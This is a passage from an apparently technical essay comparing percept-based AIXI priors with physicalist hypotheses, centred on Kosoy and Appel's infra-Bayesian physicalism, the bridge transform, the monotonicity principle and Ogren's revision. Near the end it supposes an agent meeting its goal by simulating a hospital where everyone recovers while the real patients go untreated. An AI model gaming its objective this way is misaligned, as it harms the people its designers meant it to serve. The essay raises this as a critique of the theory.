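The agent can't help a patient until somebody decides which states of a program count as a patient, and the designers need a rule for this that works in every program with an appreciable weight. In the white card example, only someone who wanted to report the agent's beliefs had to decide which states counted as the card.

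### Do realists do any better?

A defender of these agents can fairly reply that the sealed room is a problem for everybody. A realist can't look inside either, so she also has to judge how likely it is that someone is there. Even if she refuses to assign a probability, she still has to decide whether to press the button.

She might answer that she has evidence about sealed rooms in general, perhaps from opening a hundred others and finding someone in each. The agent can use such evidence too. After a hundred occupied rooms, a program that leaves this one empty probably needs a longer exception. If the exception takes 40 bits, the agent stops helping only if a change of machine shifts the difference in length by more than 41 bits. Most machines that anyone would naturally choose might well give the same result. The choice of machine is troubling mainly when the difference is small, as it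 was in the example, and a realist would probably be unsure about those cases too.

So the reply shows that predicting percepts didn't create the problem, but neither the reply nor the loss bound justifies any particular probability. A designer who cares about the person in the room therefore needs some other reason to trust the prior about things the agent will never detect.

A phenomenalist can instead reply that only experience matters, but that this includes other people's experience. Caring only about experience doesn't commit her to caring only about her own, just as a doctor who cares only about health needn't care only about his own. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares reinforcement learners with hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge actions by the pleasure they produce. AIXI is a poor match for these utilitarians because they count everybody's pleasure, while it counts only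 one number in its own input, which needn't be a pleasure.

Whether the phenomenalist can give this reply depends on how she thinks of other people. If she constructs them out of her own actual and possible experiences, as Ayer did in 1936, the occupied room and the empty room are the same to her, because she would have the same experiences either way, and there is nothing in the room to care about. If she follows Bolender, she starts with the truths about everyone's experience, including the person's pain. The two programs then describe different worlds, and she can want to help as much as any realist does.

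Her theory of value shortens one part of the designers' task, because they only have to find the experiences in an arbitrary program. They don't have to find temperatures, cards or corridors, except as means to something else. But experiences may be the hardest things to find, since two people who agree about everything a program computes can still disagree about whether it contains any pain. She also needs a probability that someone is in the room, just as the realist does.

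## Do hypotheses without a privileged observer avoid these problems?

Every program in AIXI's sum must output a stream of percepts for one particular agent, whereas a physicalist hypothesis describes a world that includes the agent. We can test the recurrence argument by comparing the two kinds of hypothesis. If a difficulty remains when the hypotheses are physicalist, phenomenalism didn't cause it. If it disappears, defining hypotheses by percepts may have caused it, although a physicalist theory can also change other things, such as how the agent makes decisions.

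### Looking for one's own program

An agent with a physicalist hypothesis still has to connect the world the hypothesis describes with what the agent sees and does. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, thinks the agent can do this without a special bridging hypothesis. In his theory, the agent chooses a policy in advance, with an action for every input it might receive, rather than first revising its beliefs in light of its input.

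In the discussion of Bensinger's posts, Dai argued that logical facts have physical consequences. By Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2, so anyone who knows the theorem can predict that no physical computer will ever find one. The output of the agent's own program for a given input is also a logical fact. The agent can therefore ask what would happen in a world if its program output "flip the switch" after a red reading. To ask this, it doesn't need a rule that singles out one camera as its own.

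Someone still has to know which physical systems run the program. Dai replied that the same uncertainty arises about whether a machine is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem, so any agent that applies mathematics to the world needs a way to handle it. Yudkowsky thought this might supply one aspect of a bridging law but left most of the problem unsolved. It doesn't provide a prior over worlds or a method for finding the processes in a world that are equivalent to the agent's program. Dai agreed about the prior but considered it progress to reduce one problem to another that people have to solve anyway. Bensinger answered that merging two problems helps only if the merged problem is easier or teaches us something.

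Dai seems right that the agent doesn't need a separate law about itself. But until someone defines what it means for a world to run a program, his proposal mostly renames the bridge rule.

### Physics and arithmetic in one hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel proposed such a definition in 2021, as part of a theory they call infra-Bayesian physicalism. Each of its hypotheses concerns both the physical world and a list that gives a result for every program in some finite set. A hypothesis can describe the physical world in any terms, such as atoms or quantum fields. The agent doesn't know in advance which list is right. For example, one list might give 63 as the result of 7 × 9, and another might give 16.

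A hypothesis is a joint belief about the list and the physical world. For example, if someone runs a program on a computer, the number on the screen will match the number in the list.

The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that uses this joint belief to determine which programs the world runs. It compares what the world would be like if a program had one result with what it would be like if the result were different. If there is no difference, there is no evidence that the world runs the program, but if the two cases don't overlap at all, the world certainly runs it.

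Other cases fall in between. For example, a robot's program might select which arm to raise when the robot sees a red room, but the motors sometimes raise the wrong arm.

| Program's output | Left arm goes up | Right arm goes up |
|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "right" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two rows overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the probability that the world isn't running the program can be anything up to the overlap. So the world runs this program with a probability of at least 0.8.

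The robot finds itself in the same way. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can know its own source code, which takes a history of percepts and actions and returns the next action. If a hypothesis describes a world that would be different depending on what that code returns for "red room", then that world runs the code on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a red room. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify where the robot's camera is.

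The agent's goal is a loss function, which assigns higher numbers to worse outcomes. The loss depends only on the results of programs and on which programs the world runs. For each policy, the agent supposes that its own program follows that policy and calculates the expected loss. It then chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss.

### Why one probability distribution isn't enough

"Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected loss under any distribution in the set. If the agent has no idea how likely something is, the set includes distributions that give it every possible probability.

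The bridge transform needs hypotheses that are sets of probability distributions. Suppose nothing in the world depends on whether a certain program returns 0 or 1. To confirm this, the transform changes the result while leaving the physical world alone, and checks that the hypothesis still allows the resulting belief. If the hypothesis is a single distribution that gives each result a probability of 1/2, changing every 1 to a 0 gives 0 a probability of 1, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. The program therefore counts as running, although nothing depends on it. With single distributions, nearly every program always counts as running. A set that contains every way of dividing the probability between the results 0 and 1 passes the check.

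The other reason for using sets is that an agent can't hold a complete description of a world larger than itself, so the truth may not be among its hypotheses. Kosoy's example is a stream in which the agent has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but none about the odd-numbered ones. Suppose even bits are 1 with probability 0.6 and odd bits with probability 1/3. One hypothesis is right about the even bits and treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses. Another wrongly assigns 0.5 to the even bits, but assigns 0.4 to the odd ones, which is closer to the truth. The first hypothesis's log loss is about 0.04 bits higher per pair on average, so after 1,000 pairs the second typically has around $2^{39}$ times as much weight. An ordinary Bayesian agent then believes the wrong hypothesis about the even bits because of the odd ones. With a set of distributions, a hypothesis can assign 0.6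 to the even bits and leave the odd ones unconstrained.

*Embedded Agency* likewise points out that Bayesian updating requires an agent to start out large enough to fully model the ways the world might be. Sets are one way around this requirement. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses another, reflective oracles, which allow an agent with a single mixture of universes to include among its hypotheses a universe that contains the agent. Each of these universes is still a distribution over one agent's actions and percepts, so the method deals with the agent's size but keeps the privileged observer.

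### Worlds that can't be worse than nothing

The original bridge transform can establish that the world runs a given program but never that it doesn't, because for any description of the world, a finer one might reveal more programs. In Kosoy's example, something beneath the quantum fields could encode many suffering humans without anyone knowing.

This limits what the agent can value. Suppose the designers set a loss of 10 if the world runs a program for a suffering person and 0 if it doesn't. The agent judges by the worst case, which is always that the program is running, so it assigns a loss of 10 to both outcomes and has no reason to prevent the suffering. Kosoy and Appel prove that every loss function behaves like one on which running more programs never makes things worse, a requirement they call the monotonicity principle.

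The agent can still prefer a program for someone whose pain has been relieved to a program for the same person in pain, since neither outcome includes the other. But it can't prefer an outcome where neither program runs to one where only the program for the person in pain runs. For this agent, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can't make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are.

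Most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel consider several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the theory, and that we should accept the odd consequences. They also argue that an agent like this might do little damage in practice if its loss function covers the whole history of a world. A history with a torture chamber and a history without one are different computations, and neither includes the other, so the agent can prefer the one without. The agent would go wrong mainly if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. This defence seems reasonable for some loss functions, but not for one that values programs for individual people separately. Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

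In 2025, Marcus Ogren published a revision that removes the requirement, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. Roughly, his bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the physical world depends on as few computations as the hypothesis permits. A hypothesis can then specify that a program isn't running, so the losses of 10 and 0 remain distinct and designers can use any loss function.

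The revision has a drawback, which Ogren illustrates with a program that has two possible results and a world that has only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the world isn't running the program. If it then learns that the result is 1, it concludes that the world is running the program. Learning more should narrow the possibilities, but here it restores one the agent had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix and expected it to interfere with learning somehow. The agent's initial conclusion also seems overconfident, since someone who knows nothing about how a world relates to a program shouldn't be sure that they're unrelated.

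### Where is the agent?

A physicalist hypothesis contains neither the address nor the decoder that took up 299 bits in the earlier example's bridge rule. Physicalist hypotheses also answer Kosoy's complaint about the towel. An exception to physics that begins when one camera goes black now takes roughly as many bits to describe as the agent's own source code, because the laws of physics don't provide a short way to refer to that camera.

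But the hypothesis still has to connect the physical world with the results of programs. If the agent's output and the movements of the robot's arm are unrelated in the hypothesis, the bridge transform won't find the agent there. Filan asked Kosoy how hard it is to specify such connections. She replied that the prior includes hypotheses with many different connections, or none, and that evidence narrows them down. How much length a connection adds to a hypothesis therefore depends on the prior, and she said that she and Appel hadn't explicitly defined one. The addition may be small, since anyone who knows the laws of physics and how a computer is built can work out that its screen depends on its program. But until somebody defines the prior, the claim that physicalist hypotheses are shorter is only plausible.

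The theory does better with worlds that don't contain the agent. *Naturalized induction* describes five equally probable worlds and an agent that makes a certain observation. Two contain no agents, and a third contains none that makes this observation. A physicalist agent can ignore all three, because its choices don't affect the loss in a world that doesn't run its program on that history. This also lets it use theories about its own origins, such as evolution, since a theory that predicts its existence has more influence on its choices.

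The problem of unequal addresses also disappears. A million Joes with the same history are one program running on one input, and in Kosoy's view there is no further fact about how many copies there are. She asks Filan to imagine two servers in different rooms running the same AI, then two servers side by side, then one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, and it's hard to say at which point the two copies become one.

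But when the Joes open their doors and read their numbers, the world runs the same program on a million different histories. Under the hypothesis, all of these histories occur, but it gives no probability that Joe will read "1". So the agent needs some other way to compare what happens to different copies. In the original theory, a selfish agent counts only the copy that does best. Suppose two copies, one in room 1 and one in room 2, are offered the earlier bet, which pays \$40 in room 1 and costs \$60 in room 2. They accept, because the best-off copy then gains \$40 instead of nothing. They would still accept if the copy in room 2 stood to lose a million dollars. Ogren's version lets designers add up the gains and losses instead. The total is then −\$20, so the copies refuse.

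Dai has said updateless decision theory turns problems about which observer one is into ethical problems, and physicalist hypotheses do the same. One critic found this hard to accept because someone who went through many such experiments would see each outcome with some frequency, so it ought to be possible to say what to expect. Physicalist hypotheses remove the arbitrary probabilities that came from addresses, but they leave this objection unanswered.

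### What if the agent breaks?

The anvil is no longer a special difficulty. In a world where it crushes the agent's computer, the agent's program doesn't run on any later history. The agent can predict this from physics, much as it would predict the destruction of any other machine.

The physicalist hypothesis predicts the agent's death, but the designers still decide how bad that death would be. In Kosoy and Appel's version, when a history ends, a selfish agent assigns it the loss of its worst possible continuation. This resembles Wyeth and Hutter's proposal to treat missing percepts as ignorance and assume the worst. In Ogren's version, designers can give death whatever value they choose.

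Damage to memory is harder for the theory to handle. The agent's policy covers only histories whose earlier stages really took place, meaning that the world also ran the agent's program on each of them. Kosoy introduced this restriction because an agent that takes responsibility for what its program does with every false memory can't rely on its memory enough to learn. If an accident or an enemy starts the program with false memories, the agent treats whatever the program does next as an outside event. It can therefore foresee such damage and try to prevent it, which AIXI can't do. After the damage, however, the program still acts on a history that never happened, and the theory guarantees nothing about the result.

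Adding a thermometer when there are no spare bits is as awkward as before, because this theory also fixes the possible percepts and actions at the start. But a loss function that doesn't refer to the agent itself can stay the same when the agent's percepts change, so the designers could keep the same goal, though they would still need a new program.

Kosoy doesn't think every problem in this area needs physicalism. She told Filan that people could begin to study self-improvement with infra-Bayesian agents that still have a sharp boundary between themselves and the world, provided the agents can run experiments on a computer. The case in which AIXI undervalues a better chip is a self-improvement problem.

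### Other people's computations

In a physicalist hypothesis, a friend's mind and the agent's own are both programs that the world may or may not run. If a toothache is a computation, the agent can use the bridge transform to assess whether the friend has one, so it doesn't face the solipsist's difficulty in getting beyond her own mind.

Everything then depends on what counts as running a computation, and the definition is very broad. Ogren explains that if you arrange 63 items in a 7-by-9 grid, the world has in effect computed 7 × 9. Likewise, a printout of exactly how the friend's brain would respond to a toothache seems to count as running the friend's brain with a toothache. This is less absurd than it sounds, because producing the printout would normally require simulating the brain, and extra copies make no difference. But the definition concerns only what the physical world depends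 on, so it won't convince someone who thinks that a brain can feel a toothache and a printout can't.

The definition also depends on what the agent already believes. If a hypothesis takes a program's result for granted, as with 2 + 2, the world always counts as running that program. Two agents with different knowledge might therefore disagree about which programs a world runs, a worry Kosoy and Appel raise themselves. They suggest that when an agent learns a result, its memory becomes part of the physical world that depends on the result, so other agents who know this should agree with it about whether the program runs. Kosoy hopes to prove a theorem along these lines. Without one, the definition of running a program may still depend on the observer, even though the laws of physics no longer do.

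Quantum theory provides a harder test, since a single joint distribution can't always describe what several observers saw. The physicalist hypothesis in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives each possible measurement its usual quantum probabilities but leaves the correlations between measurements open, so it doesn't have to choose one joint distribution. Kosoy had told Filan, based on preliminary work, that outside strange experiments there would be only one copy of the observer and no multiverse. The later work found counterexamples to the claims that there is only one copy in general and that the theory gives exactly the textbook probability that an observation doesn't occur. It does prove bounds on how far the two probabilities can differ, so an observation that textbook quantum theory makes very unlikely probably doesn't occur on this theory either. These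 results concern a simplified agent with a memory tape, and the work describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

### Caring about what the world computes

A physicalist agent can care about the person in the sealed room without any special construction, because its loss function isn't defined over percepts. But it still has to rely on its prior for the probability that somebody is there, so the problem of values that depend on an arbitrary choice of prior remains.

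The theory also avoids one kind of ontological crisis. If the agent replaces atoms with quantum fields in its model of physics, its goal can still apply, because the goal concerns computations and the same ones may run under the new physics. Kosoy and Appel considered defining loss over physical states instead, but rejected this because somebody would have to specify how each new physics gives rise to the things people value. That specification would be another bridge rule with the same faults.

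Designers still have to choose the computations. To build an agent that wants diamonds, they would pick a theory of physics in which they can define "diamond", and tell the agent to value worlds that compute histories of that theory with diamonds in them. Kosoy and Appel note that a classical definition and a quantum one might agree in our world but differ in others, and they say neither is the right one. De Blanc's agent had a similar problem when its corridor grew longer. Choosing the computations that make up a hospital patient is presumably much harder than choosing those for a diamond.

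Another consequence, which Kosoy accepts, is that a simulation of a thing is worth as much to this agent as the thing itself. An agent that wants patients to recover could therefore run a detailed simulation of a hospital in which everybody recovers. In the original theory, a loss function over whole histories counts only the best history that the world computes, so once the simulation was running, the untreated patients outside it would add nothing to the loss. The agent would know exactly which patients were simulated, so it wouldn't be deceiving itself, but it would still neglect the patients its designers had in mind. Ogren's revision allows a loss function that counts both hospitals, but the designers would have to think to specify one.

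### How much has anyone proved?

The main theorems show that the bridge transform always exists and never changes what the agent believed about physics and the results of programs. They also show that, in the original version, a more precise hypothesis never leads to a less precise conclusion about which programs run. Kosoy and Appel further prove that an ordinary hypothesis with a sharp boundary between agent and environment can be translated into their theory without changing the expected loss of any policy, under some conditions on how the environment works. These proofs cover finite sets and a fixed number of steps.

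Nobody has proved anything comparable to the inductor's loss bound. Kosoy told Filan that their article contained no such result, though she thought simple ones were within reach, for instance when a free experiment would reveal which world the agent is in. Ogren still regards the missing theory of learning as the biggest gap. The claim that physicalist agents learn faster because they don't have to discover who they are is therefore a conjecture. So is the claim that Christiano's beings would have less influence on them. The beings could still try to influence these agents, but without long bridge rules their false hypotheses would lose much of their advantage over the true one.

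Kosoy and Appel observe that an agent with ordinary percept-based hypotheses could behave like a selfish physicalist agent, one that cares only about its own percepts and actions, by using an unusual prior. Writing down that prior requires the agent's source code. AIXI can't do this because it is uncomputable and has no finite code, but Kosoy thinks that some agents with access to a computer might discover physicalism for themselves. A selfish agent could therefore have the advantages of physicalism while predicting only percepts, because those advantages come from which hypotheses have high weight.
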